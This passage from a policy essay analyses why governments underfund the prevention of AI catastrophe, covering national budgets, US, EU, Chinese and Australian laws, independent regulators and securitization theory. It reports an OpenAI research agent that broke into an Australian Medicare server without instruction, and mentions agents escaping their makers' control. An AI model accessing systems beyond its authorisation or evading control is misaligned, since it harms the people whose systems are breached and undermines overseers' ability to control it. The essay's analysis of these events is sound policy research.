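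EU spending is harder to compare because the European Commission's AI Office both enforces the EU's AI law and promotes the technology. When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned more than 140 staff in five units, one of them for AI safety, so the office's total budget would overstate what the EU spends on preventing catastrophe. In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI, most of it private.

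### The American change of course

In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about their most powerful models and share the results of safety tests. The order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and it didn't stop anyone from building or releasing one. The dangers it listed included AI that evades human control through deception.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed another that made American "dominance" in AI the goal. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*.

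The Action Plan did address some dangers. It directed CAISI to examine advanced models for national security risks and called for research on making AI easier to understand and control. But it justified that research largely by the need to rely on AI in defence and other uses where lives are at stake. The idea of a race also predates Trump. Biden had restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, and his national security memorandum of October 2024 treated American leadership in AI as a security goal. The two administrations disagreed, however, about whether safety reporting would slow the country down.

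In September 2026, after reports of AI agents escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. By November, according to ABC News, his administration hadn't said how it would check that they complied. The White House said he had also asked his council of science advisers for a report on AI's risks.

### Europe's delayed timetable

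The EU's AI Act of 2024 is the broadest law of its kind. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses "systemic risk", and requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. An official code of practice, published in July 2025, lists loss of control and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons among the dangers to assess. The Act's duties for these models took effect in August 2025, and a year later the Commission gained the power to fine companies that ignore them.

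In November 2025, after pressure from industry and several member states, the Commission proposed to postpone another part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The proposal would move them from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The Commission wanted to give companies time, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Because the proposal kept the duties that bear most directly on catastrophe, the delay is better evidence that the EU had become more worried about competitiveness than that it had changed its mind about extreme risks, though many people saw it as a European retreat on AI safety.

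### China's position and measures

China's leaders have described the danger about as plainly as Western leaders have. In October 2023 Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to remain under human control. In November 2024 he agreed with Biden that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that AI brings unprecedented risks and opportunities, and asked for early-warning and emergency-response systems. That year's national emergency plan included AI security incidents. A government-backed safety framework, which China updated in September 2025, discusses loss of control and its threat to human survival.

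Some of China's measures are stricter than any American federal rule. A company must pass a security assessment and register its model before offering a generative AI service to the public in China. The assessment mostly covers political content, discrimination, privacy and similar harms. Officials could also use it to check for catastrophic risks, but the requirement isn't evidence that they do. The safety framework is guidance, not law.

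The Chinese government promotes AI as vigorously as Washington does. A 2017 plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in August 2025 the "AI Plus" policy set a goal of bringing AI agents and devices into 90% of their potential uses by 2030. The state has created a fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion) for the industry. China doesn't publish a budget for research on catastrophic AI risk or a total for military AI, so nobody can calculate the ratios in the table for China. Judging by the public record, China's government, which doesn't face competitive elections, has acted much like governments that do, giving serious warnings about AI while promoting it on a large scale.

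### Laws that name catastrophic harm

California, home to most of the leading American AI companies, passed the first American law aimed at catastrophic risk from advanced AI. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In that incident, the AI must have helped with weapons of mass destruction, committed a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Large developers must publish their plans for managing these risks and report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

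New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates a state office to oversee them. The legislature had passed a bill with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul reduced those limits to $1 million and $3 million.

The two laws are exceptions to the pattern of inaction, but they mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing, and a $1 million fine is trivial to a company that spends billions on computers. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which several AI companies had opposed. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and allowed the state to sue those that didn't.

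In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would suspend some state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about advanced AI. The draft would also authorise $100 million a year for the federal AI security centre from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology consultancy. Even if the draft became law, Congress would have to provide the money in a separate vote. Later that month, a House committee approved Obernolte's bill to put the centre into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026).

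Some of the draft's safety rules moved into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The bill would require audits and transparency reports from the developers of the most advanced models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In August, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, Democratic congressman Suhas Subramanyam tried to add rules on containing AI models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) gave Trump's opposition to regulation as one obstacle.

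Congress moved much faster on power for data centres. Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act in September. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November (Edwards, 2026, *What BAAJA bill means for data centers*), and Trump had signed it by 3 December. It speeds up permits for energy and infrastructure projects, which Blum (2026) described as a major boost to the AI boom in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*. The law would also make large data centres pay more of the cost of the grid. On the day Trump's signing became known, the Senate unanimously agreed to an exemption for some of them. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, warned that the exemption might cover services such as ChatGPT (Johnson, 2026, *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole*).

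### Australia after the Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent that had been told to research medical spending broke into a statistics website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It was an internal agent without the safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another government body, it ran commands on the Medicare server and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

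Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents the government gave to parliament. OpenAI recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September in an email to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff noticed it about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. So about three months passed before the country's leaders knew, and OpenAI was responsible for all but nine days of the delay.

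The government then set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and on 10 November it accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. Ministers announced an AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies that broke safety rules, refused independent checks or were slow to report incidents. The government will also consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to stop its AI from causing harm, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the direct effects of the breach had been minor but that similar failures elsewhere might be more serious. He had also used the breach to argue for global safeguards (Pearlman, *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, 2026).

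The breach probably made Australia's planned AI laws stronger, since the regulator and the proposed criminal offence came afterwards, but it can't have been the original reason for them. In December 2025 the Australian government had dropped an earlier plan for mandatory AI "guardrails" and chosen to rely mostly on existing laws, but it changed direction before the breach became public. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026), a Reuters report, says that ministers were already talking more about tighter regulation and that Australia was preparing AI laws to start in 2027.

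The response could also be reasonable rather than an emotional overreaction. An agent with a harmless task had hacked a government server without anyone telling it to, which is evidence about how well companies control their systems. A government that had doubted such warnings would have good reason to change its mind.

The Australian case is less encouraging for other countries. Australia has no leading AI company, so most of the cost of its rules would fall on foreign businesses. The United States had similar incidents, and its president responded by asking companies to police themselves. Most of the Australian proposals concern security breaches and reporting, although independent checks could reveal more serious dangers. The laws aren't due until 2027, and public interest may have faded by then.

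### Testing the explanations against the record

The American centre's $10 million budget is one of the most useful pieces of evidence because hardly anyone publicly opposes raising it. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money, so lobbying by the biggest companies is a poor explanation for the budget's size. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the centre "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop (2026)). Yet the White House's 2027 budget request proposed cuts to the centre's parent institute while boosting AI, according to Government Executive's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump’s FY27 budget* (2026).

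Doubt about the risk doesn't explain the figure well. An official who was unsure whether AI could cause a catastrophe should want the centre's test results, and the calculation above shows how little the extra money would need to achieve. Free-riding doesn't fit easily either. In Olson's theory the largest member of a group has the strongest reason to pay, but the US government spends an eighth as much as Britain's with an economy about eight times the size, so Britain spends roughly 60 times more in proportion to its economy. The US government might still be free-riding by relying on American companies to pay for safety themselves, which Olson's comparison between countries doesn't cover.

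Several possibilities remain, and they are hard to separate. Officials may treat the risk as practically zero, or they may never consider a budget line that is only 0.5% of the parent institute's budget. They may also worry that a stronger centre would become a regulator.

Party and ideology explain the timing of the January 2025 revocation better than short electoral horizons or discounting do. Biden and Trump both had four-year terms, so a short horizon can't by itself explain why Biden issued the AI order and Trump revoked it. If anything, Trump had more freedom from voters because he couldn't run again. In the model of Bonfiglioli and Gancia described earlier, such a president should invest more in prevention, and Trump did the opposite. A president may still care about his party's next candidate, though, and one case is weak evidence against a model. Trump did restore the higher official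 discount rates in the same month, but he justified revoking the order as a way to remove barriers to innovation, not by appraising its costs and benefits.

Crowding out has more support, although the data-centre law complicates it. Congress passed that major AI infrastructure bill in under three months, so it wasn't simply too busy for AI. But the law promised to lower electricity bills, which were an immediate concern in the midterm elections. Congress acted on the part of AI policy that was already costing voters money, which is roughly what crowding out predicts.

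Lobbying explains regulation better than it explains budgets. The laws that passed in California and New York were weaker than earlier versions that companies had fought, and in 2025 technology investors and executives launched a political fund with more than $100 million to oppose candidates who favoured strict AI rules. But in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws, even though much of the industry wanted the ban. Fear of losing a race to China would produce similar resistance to strict rules, and companies appeal to that fear when they lobby, so it is seldom clear from a weakened bill whether lobbying or fear of China mattered more.

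The lack of an agreed remedy is a fair excuse for not adopting expensive measures, but a poor one for spending little on research. Experts acknowledge the gap, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes the international report's conclusion that existing safety practices are insufficient. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets out a long research agenda that includes ways to assess the risk of losing control and to verify that AI systems behave as intended. A government held back only by the lack of a remedy would be increasing its funding for that work. Britain, which funds more of it than most, plans a flat budget.

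Almost none of this shows that governments undervalue AI catastrophe in the strict sense defined at the start, which requires officials to accept a probability and then act as if it were lower. Leigh came close to meeting that standard, but he doesn't set AI policy, and most governments have never committed to a probability. The table lists observations that would help distinguish between the explanations.

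| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Discounting | An official appraisal rejects a safety programme at 7% that would pass at 3% |
| Short terms in office | Leaders of both parties do more when they can't run again, or when a danger is due before the next election |
| Rounding to zero | Spending jumps after a vivid incident that taught experts nothing new |
| Crowding out | Safety bills advance in quiet months and stall during crises, with the same supporters throughout |
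| Doubt about the estimates | The government pays for better tests, publishes them and changes policy when the results are bad |
| Free-riding | Spending rises when another country offers to match it |
| Lobbying | Measures that cost companies nothing pass easily, and costly ones fail even when officials support them |
| No agreed remedy | Research funding grows, and larger programmes follow once a method works |
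| Fear of losing a race | A government accepts limits once it can verify that its rival has accepted them too |

Governments could produce some of this evidence cheaply. If the British Treasury or the White House budget office published an appraisal of even one AI safety programme, outsiders could see which risk estimate, discount rate and value of life it used, and whether any of these caused the programme to fail the appraisal.

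## Independent agencies as a remedy for short horizons

Ministers facing an election could drop an AI safety programme even if the finance ministry had published an appraisal in favour of it. One proposed remedy is to give some of these decisions to an agency whose leaders don't have to win elections. Many countries already do this with interest rates, so most of the theory and evidence is about central banks.

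### Promises that governments have reason to break

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed that a government may break a sensible promise even if it cares only about the public's welfare. One of their examples was a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. But once people have built houses, protecting them is worth the cost, so the government pays for the defences. People foresee this and build. Economists call such a policy time-inconsistent, because it is the best policy to announce but no longer the best one when the time comes to carry it out.

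Inflation works in a similar way. Suppose employment rises above its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expected, and the government would like employment to be 4 points above normal. It tries to minimise

b × π² + (y − 4)²

where π is inflation, y is how far employment is above normal, and b is how much the government dislikes inflation. If people expected no inflation, the government would create some to raise employment. People know this, so they expect inflation of 4/b, which is just high enough to remove the temptation. Employment ends up at its normal level on average, and the country has inflation for nothing.

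*The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. But such a banker does less to protect jobs when a shock hits the economy. In this example, a fraction b/(1 + b) of each shock reaches employment. The table assumes that the public's own b is 1 and that a typical shock is 3 points. The last column measures the harm by the public's preferences, excluding the part that no banker can change.

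| Banker's dislike of inflation (b) | Average inflation | Share of a shock that reaches employment | Loss to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the same as the public's | 4% | 50% | 20.5 |
| 4 | 1% | 80% | 7.1 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 100% | 9.0 |

The best banker therefore puts a "large, but finite" weight on inflation, as Rogoff wrote. A later paper, *Optimal Inflation Targets, `Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, found that in the simplest case, giving the bank a suitable inflation target works even better, because it removes the excess inflation without making employment less stable.

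A promise about AI could fail in the same way as the promise about the flood plain. A government might announce that it will block the release of any model that fails a safety test. By the time a model fails, its developer has spent billions of dollars, customers are waiting, and a foreign rival is about to release something similar. Even a leader with no election to face might then allow the release. Companies that expect this have less reason to build models that would pass.

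An agency can keep a promise that has become inconvenient only if its leaders care more about safety than the government does at that moment. Politicians' short terms in office are a separate problem, and the agency's leaders need job security to look further ahead than politicians do.

### Inflation in sixteen countries

In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, Alesina and Summers (1993) compared 16 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. They used averages for 1955 to 1988, according to a Macmillan textbook chart, *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*. Inflation tended to be higher and more variable where politicians controlled the central bank. Political control seemed to make little difference to growth or unemployment, a result more favorable to independence than Rogoff's theory would suggest.

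The comparison doesn't show that independence caused the low inflation. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and a public that hates inflation may both demand an independent bank and punish any government that lets prices rise. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* argues more generally that such studies may have found only the immediate cause of low inflation. It also questions how researchers turn legal rules into scores, and objects that some of the data mix periods of fixed and floating exchange rates, in which central banks perform quite differently.

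The St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation* counts no strongly independent central banks in the 1980s and 28 in 2003, though the later sample is larger. It concludes that independence does much more to explain the fall in inflation in emerging and developing economies than in advanced ones. So the evidence for delegating to independent agencies is decent but not overwhelming, even in monetary policy, where economists have studied it most.

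### A target that nobody can observe

Governments publish inflation figures every month, so the public can see within a year or two whether a central bank is missing its target, but nobody can observe the probability of an AI catastrophe. If an agency claimed to have cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, and an observer thought the claim was 50% likely to be true, even 30 years without a catastrophe should raise that figure only to 54%.

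Nuclear regulators also have to manage disasters that are too rare for past cases to show how likely they are. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses a benchmark of one case of serious core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Engineers can estimate whether a plant meets it by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and operators. No comparable list of parts and failure rates exists for an AI system that might deceive its developers.

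A legislature could instead give an AI agency targets for things it can count, such as the share of advanced models that outside experts test before release, or the time companies take to report incidents. Measuring these would reveal the kind of procedural failure that inspectors could have found at Fukushima in 2010. But an agency could meet every target even if the tests failed to detect the danger.

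Central banks have another protection that an AI agency would lack. If a president threatens a central bank, investors may demand higher interest rates on government debt the same day. No market imposes a similar penalty on a government that weakens an AI safety agency.

### Four agencies that deal with long-term risks

Some existing agencies have a task closer to preventing AI catastrophe. The table gives their main powers.

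| Agency | Created | Main power |
|---|---|---|
| UK Climate Change Committee | 2008 | Ministers must reply to its yearly progress reports and explain any departure from its advice on emissions limits |
| Future Generations Commissioner for Wales | 2015 | Public bodies must take reasonable steps to follow its recommendations, or explain why not |
| Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority | 2012 | It can refuse licences and stop reactors |
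| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 1975 | It can refuse licences, impose fines and shut reactors |

The British committee advises on legally binding "carbon budgets", each of which limits the country's emissions over five years. Parliament set the first six at the levels the committee recommended, and Britain met the first three. The 2008 recession and the decline of coal made those limits easier to meet, so the committee's work doesn't fully explain why Britain met them. The law also gave outsiders grounds to sue. In 2022 and 2024, campaigners persuaded the High Court that the government's plans for meeting the limits were unlawful.

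The clearest test in Wales came in 2019, when the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled a £1.6 billion motorway near Newport that the commissioner had opposed and a planning inspector had supported. Drakeford cited the road's cost as well as environmental harm, so he might have cancelled it without the commissioner's opposition. Neither the British committee nor the Welsh commissioner can overrule an elected government, which limits what they could do about a danger ministers wanted to ignore.

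After the 2011 Fukushima accident, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced a regulator inside the economy ministry. The authority wrote stricter safety standards in 2013, and no Japanese reactor ran between September of that year and August 2015. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident, and power companies had restarted 14 by the end of 2025. In 2020 a company had to stop a reactor at its Sendai plant after missing the authority's deadline for anti-terrorism works. In 2024 the authority refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it couldn't rule out an active fault underneath.

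The old regulator would hardly have done this. But the new one started work soon after a catastrophe, with the support of a frightened public, so the disaster may explain the change in behaviour as much as the agency's independence does. Pressure from the government has since returned. In 2023 the authority approved a change that lets reactors operate for more than 60 years, although one of its five commissioners objected that the change wasn't based on safety.

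Caution also did harm. Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that electricity prices rose after Japan's reactors stopped, that people heated their homes less as a result, and that this caused more deaths than the nuclear accident. The regulator was only partly responsible, since local opposition and lawsuits also kept reactors closed. Still, the result is consistent with Rogoff's warning about a guardian who cares about only one danger.

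The American NRC has used its powers against companies too. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Nobody has shown that radiation from an accident at an American commercial reactor has killed anyone. President Trump's executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025) presents a decline in new reactors as the downside of that record. The government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two of those authorised since have begun commercial operation. High building costs and cheap gas also discouraged new plants.

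In the order, the White House accuses the NRC of trying to protect Americans from "the most remote risks" without enough regard for the cost. This complaint is unusual in the history of neglected disasters because it implies that an insulated agency can give small probabilities too much weight. Sunstein made a similar complaint about regulators who overreact. Whether or not the White House is right about reactors, the NRC is good evidence that specialists with legal powers don't have to ignore small risks.

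### What Trump v. Slaughter leaves of independence

An agency works as a commitment device only if it is hard for a later government to abandon. In the United States, the usual method was to give the members of a commission fixed terms and let the president remove them only for serious failings.

In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. He told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and didn't accuse them of any failing. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for Trump by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled a 1935 decision that had protected commissioners from such dismissals. The court held that writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them are all uses of executive power,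 and that the president must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it.

The president can probably now fire members of dozens of other commissions at will, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The three dissenting justices objected that the ruling upset more than a century of law and practice, and predicted chaos for lower courts and agencies.

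The one exception so far is the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Trump tried to dismiss one of its governors, Lisa Cook, over allegations of mortgage fraud. No president had fired a governor before in the bank's 111 years, according to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026). The Court let her stay in office while she fights the case. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) explains that five of the nine justices upheld the governors' protection from dismissal because the bank resembles two national banks that Congress created soon after the country's founding. It suggests that the Court might look for similar precedents when it considers other agencies. Such a precedent would be hard to find for an AI regulator.

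A president can also control an agency without firing anyone. Another of Trump's orders, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (Federal Register, 2025), requires independent agencies to submit their significant rules to the White House for review before publication. It lets the budget office block their spending on particular activities, where the law allows, and makes the president's and attorney general's reading of the law binding on agency staff. The order exempts monetary policy.

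The NRC shows how these powers work together. In May 2025 Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months, cut staff, and weigh the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump fires Democratic commissioner of independent agency that oversees nuclear safety* (2025) reports that in June he fired a commissioner, Christopher Hanson, whose term ran until 2029. Michigan Public's *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) quotes a White House spokeswoman, who explained that organisations work better when leaders are "rowing in the same direction".

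Nearly 30 former NRC officials and employees protested that the dismissal put politics above safety, Gardner reported for Reuters. The American Nuclear Society (2025), a professional body that favours nuclear power, warned that arbitrary removals could delay new reactors by making regulation less predictable. Critics said Trump could use the *Slaughter* ruling against the NRC, according to Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026) in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies that oversee*.

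The NRC has since rewritten many of its procedures. In September 2026 it proposed a broad overhaul of its reactor rules to carry out Trump's order (Law360, *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs*). Another new NRC rule, *NRC Reviews of Reactor Designs Previously Authorized by U.S. Department of Energy*, makes it easier for companies to rely on safety reviews by other departments. Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026) reports that the agency's independent safety advisers will concentrate on novel designs and the most important safety issues.

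These changes may be sensible. Congress had asked for more efficient licensing in 2024, and the NRC says its new timetable for hearings leaves the standards for a licence unchanged (Newsroom America (2026), *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases*). The agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended its autonomy while arguing that rising demand for power requires quicker decisions (Acharya (2026), *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). But a president who wanted the agency to worry less about remote risks was able to push it in that direction within 18 months. The hurry was partly due to AI's demand for electricity.

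### How long an agency needs to last

Other countries' agencies aren't permanent either. A British government with a majority in Parliament can abolish any agency, and in October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the act that created the Climate Change Committee, which all but a handful of MPs had supported in 2008. But repeal requires a public vote in Parliament, which is harder than dismissing someone by email.

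An agency that might be closed can still be worth having if the danger is close. Suppose it begins work in 2027 and faces a one-in-four chance of permanent closure at the start of each new four-year term. On the Forecasting Research Institute panel's figures for fast AI progress, with the risk spread evenly within each period, the agency would be in place for about 31% of the risk up to 2100, or about 55% if the chance of closure were one in ten. In both cases, it would be in place for all of the risk before the end of 2030.

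### Existing AI bodies and proposals for stronger ones

The AI institutes have much weaker foundations than these agencies. British ministers set up the AI Security Institute inside the science department without an act of Parliament, and it depends on companies' cooperation to test their models. The American centre also began without legislation, so a bill to put it into law would matter even without more money. The European Commission, by contrast, can demand information about the most capable models, evaluate them, fine their developers, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. However, its AI Office is part of the Commission, so it isn't an independent agency.

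In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI systems above a certain level of capability and withdraw the licences of companies that broke its rules. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body. After *Slaughter*, a president could dismiss the heads of any such federal body, because granting and withdrawing licences are plainly executive powers.

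A body that only gathered information for Congress might keep its protection. The Supreme Court noted that an earlier case had treated "investigative and informative" powers differently from the power to sue. But elsewhere in the ruling it called investigation executive, so a body that could force companies to hand over their models would be on uncertain ground. American law may therefore allow an AI agency to be powerful or protected, but probably not both. (States can still protect their own regulators, unless Congress overrides their AI laws.)

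Congress could use procedural rules to make an agency harder to control. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or a supermajority for any decision, and warns that either could stop an agency from acting. For AI, the effect of a deadlock would depend on whether companies need a licence before releasing a model. If they do, a deadlocked agency would keep both safe and dangerous models off the market. If they may release any model the agency hasn't banned, a deadlocked agency would be unable to stop the release of dangerous ones.

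Another proposal, from Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, is for governments to set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them, with companies choosing which regulator to hire. A company that chooses and pays its own inspector will tend to prefer a lenient one. To address this problem in pollution audits, Esther Duflo and colleagues worked with the Indian state of Gujarat to assign auditors to factories at random, pay them from a common fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. Pollution is much easier to recheck than the risk that an AI system will escape control, but a government could copy the way Gujarat chose and paid its auditors.

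### Which causes of undervaluation an agency could correct

The strongest case for an independent agency is that it would raise the political weight in the decision rule. In the earlier example, an agency whose staff counted the testing programme's whole benefit would value it at $500 billion instead of $50 billion. This helps only if the agency makes the decision, because a minister who is merely advised by it can still apply the lower weight.

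An agency's staff would also keep working on AI when another crisis occupied the cabinet. Legislators would still decide its budget, however, so other priorities could crowd out its funding. Its specialists would be less likely than ministers to treat a small probability as zero, and their tests could resolve some of the uncertainty about the risk.

Making an agency independent does less to correct discounting, because finance ministries set the rates. In the United States, the 2025 executive order on independent agencies could even increase the effect of discounting. A new AI commission would have to send its main rules to the White House, where officials would probably expect results calculated at a discount rate of 7% as well as 3%.

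### Legitimacy, capture, expertise and rivals

Chief Justice John Roberts gave the democratic objection to independent agencies in the *Slaughter* ruling. He wrote that when an elected president controls the officials and they do badly, people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". That is a good argument for most policy, but it is weaker for extinction because no voters would be left to hold anyone accountable. A legislature could also choose how much risk to accept and leave the agency to apply that choice, much as Parliament votes on the limits that the Climate Change Committee recommends. The choice should stay with elected politicians because Jones's calculations show that reasonable people could accept very different risks for the sake of AI's benefits, and expertise in computer science doesn't settle which of them is right.

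Capture is a harder problem, because an agency would rely on AI companies' expertise much as Japan's old nuclear regulator relied on the power companies'. Rules against moving between the agency and the industry would make staff less likely to favour the companies, but would also make it harder to hire people who understand the technology. The British institute has recruited researchers from leading AI companies, so an agency can have its own expertise, though these researchers' knowledge will go out of date quickly. Publishing test results would let outsiders notice when the agency was too lenient.

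An independent agency can do least about a race with other states. It could hold back American companies but not Chinese ones, and a government that feared losing would probably exempt its armed forces, as the EU's AI Act does. The NRC doesn't regulate the military's reactors either. The best reply is that trustworthy inspectors could help governments agree to mutual limits, because each side would have better evidence that the other was complying. But after *Slaughter*, a Chinese leader would have to consider that a president could dismiss the heads of the American inspectorate for reporting something inconvenient. American officials would have at least as much reason to doubt inspectors who answered to the Communist Party.

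## Declaring AI catastrophe a security threat

Military and intelligence budgets usually survive a change of government. Some people who worry about AI want governments to treat AI catastrophe as a security threat, hoping that prevention would get the same steady support. Others think this would make a catastrophe more likely, because governments would worry even more about losing to a rival.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

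Securitization is the process by which an issue comes to count as a matter of survival. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security*, which Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises. A speaker with authority, such as a minister or a general, declares an existential threat to something people value and asks for extraordinary measures such as secrecy, emergency powers or force. If the audience accepts this, the speaker has securitized the issue. The audience may be the public, or only the legislators and officials whose consent the government needs. The thing under threat is usually the state, but it can be an economy, a religious community or an ecosystem.

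The process of declaring something a security threat doesn't depend on how large the danger is. Traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do, but governments have suspended civil rights and built large surveillance programmes because of terrorism.

Security status could correct several causes of undervaluation. An urgent threat goes to the top of a cabinet's agenda, so other problems are less likely to crowd it out. Security departments have permanent staff who ask for money every year, as American counterterrorism agencies have since 2001. Both parties usually support these departments, and Congress has passed a defence policy bill every year for more than sixty years. Leaders also expect blame if they leave the country open to attack, which raises the political weight in the decision rule. If that weight rose from a tenth to a half, the testing programme in the earlier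 example would be worth $250 billion to the government instead of $50 billion.

The history of nuclear weapons gives reason to doubt that declaring AI catastrophe a security threat is enough to make governments address it. Nuclear war is as clear a security issue as any, yet Rendall argues in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise* that each successive government may fail to address it. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which summarises *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), reports that many Americans and Russians think nuclear war has a sizable chance of killing them but don't name it among their country's biggest problems. A 1986 study found that people saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future that they could do nothing about.

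Politicians can reason the same way. If deterrence had a 1% chance of failing each year, a president would have a 96% chance of finishing a four-year term without a nuclear war, while a country that relied on deterrence for a century would have only a 37% chance of avoiding one. Treating nuclear weapons as a security issue brought them enormous budgets, but it didn't lead politicians to plan further ahead.

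### Ten attempts to protect humanity

Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, introduced the term "macrosecuritisation" for security claims made on behalf of something larger than a state, such as a civilisation, the "free world" or humanity. They had earlier argued that most security claims concern states and similar groups, because such groups can easily cast each other as threats. Someone who speaks for all of humanity has no obvious enemy to point to and no world government to persuade.

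In a dissertation he finished shortly before his death in 2023, the Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears asked why states so often fail to act on threats to everyone. He studied ten attempts to macrosecuritize a danger. He counted an attempt as a failure if someone with a reasonable claim to speak on the issue called the danger an existential threat to humanity and proposed extraordinary action, but states didn't do enough to reduce or neutralise the threat.

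By that standard, the efforts against nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, nuclear winter and the ozone hole succeeded at least in part. The efforts to bring atomic energy under international control, prohibit nuclear weapons, and address AI and biodiversity loss failed, as did two separate efforts on climate change. *Nathan Sears* (Belfield, 2023), a tribute by a Cambridge researcher who knew Sears, divides the cases in nearly the same way.

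Sears studied three cases in depth: atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. In his abstract, reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, he says the outcome depends mainly on whether the great powers agree. Agreement is possible when leaders think of the danger as a threat to humanity. When they think mainly of national security, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat", and each power looks after its own strength. He thought the national view tends to win when the balance of power is unstable, when the domestic groups that favour it have more influence, and when leaders personally see the rival as the greater danger.

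### The failure to control atomic energy in 1946

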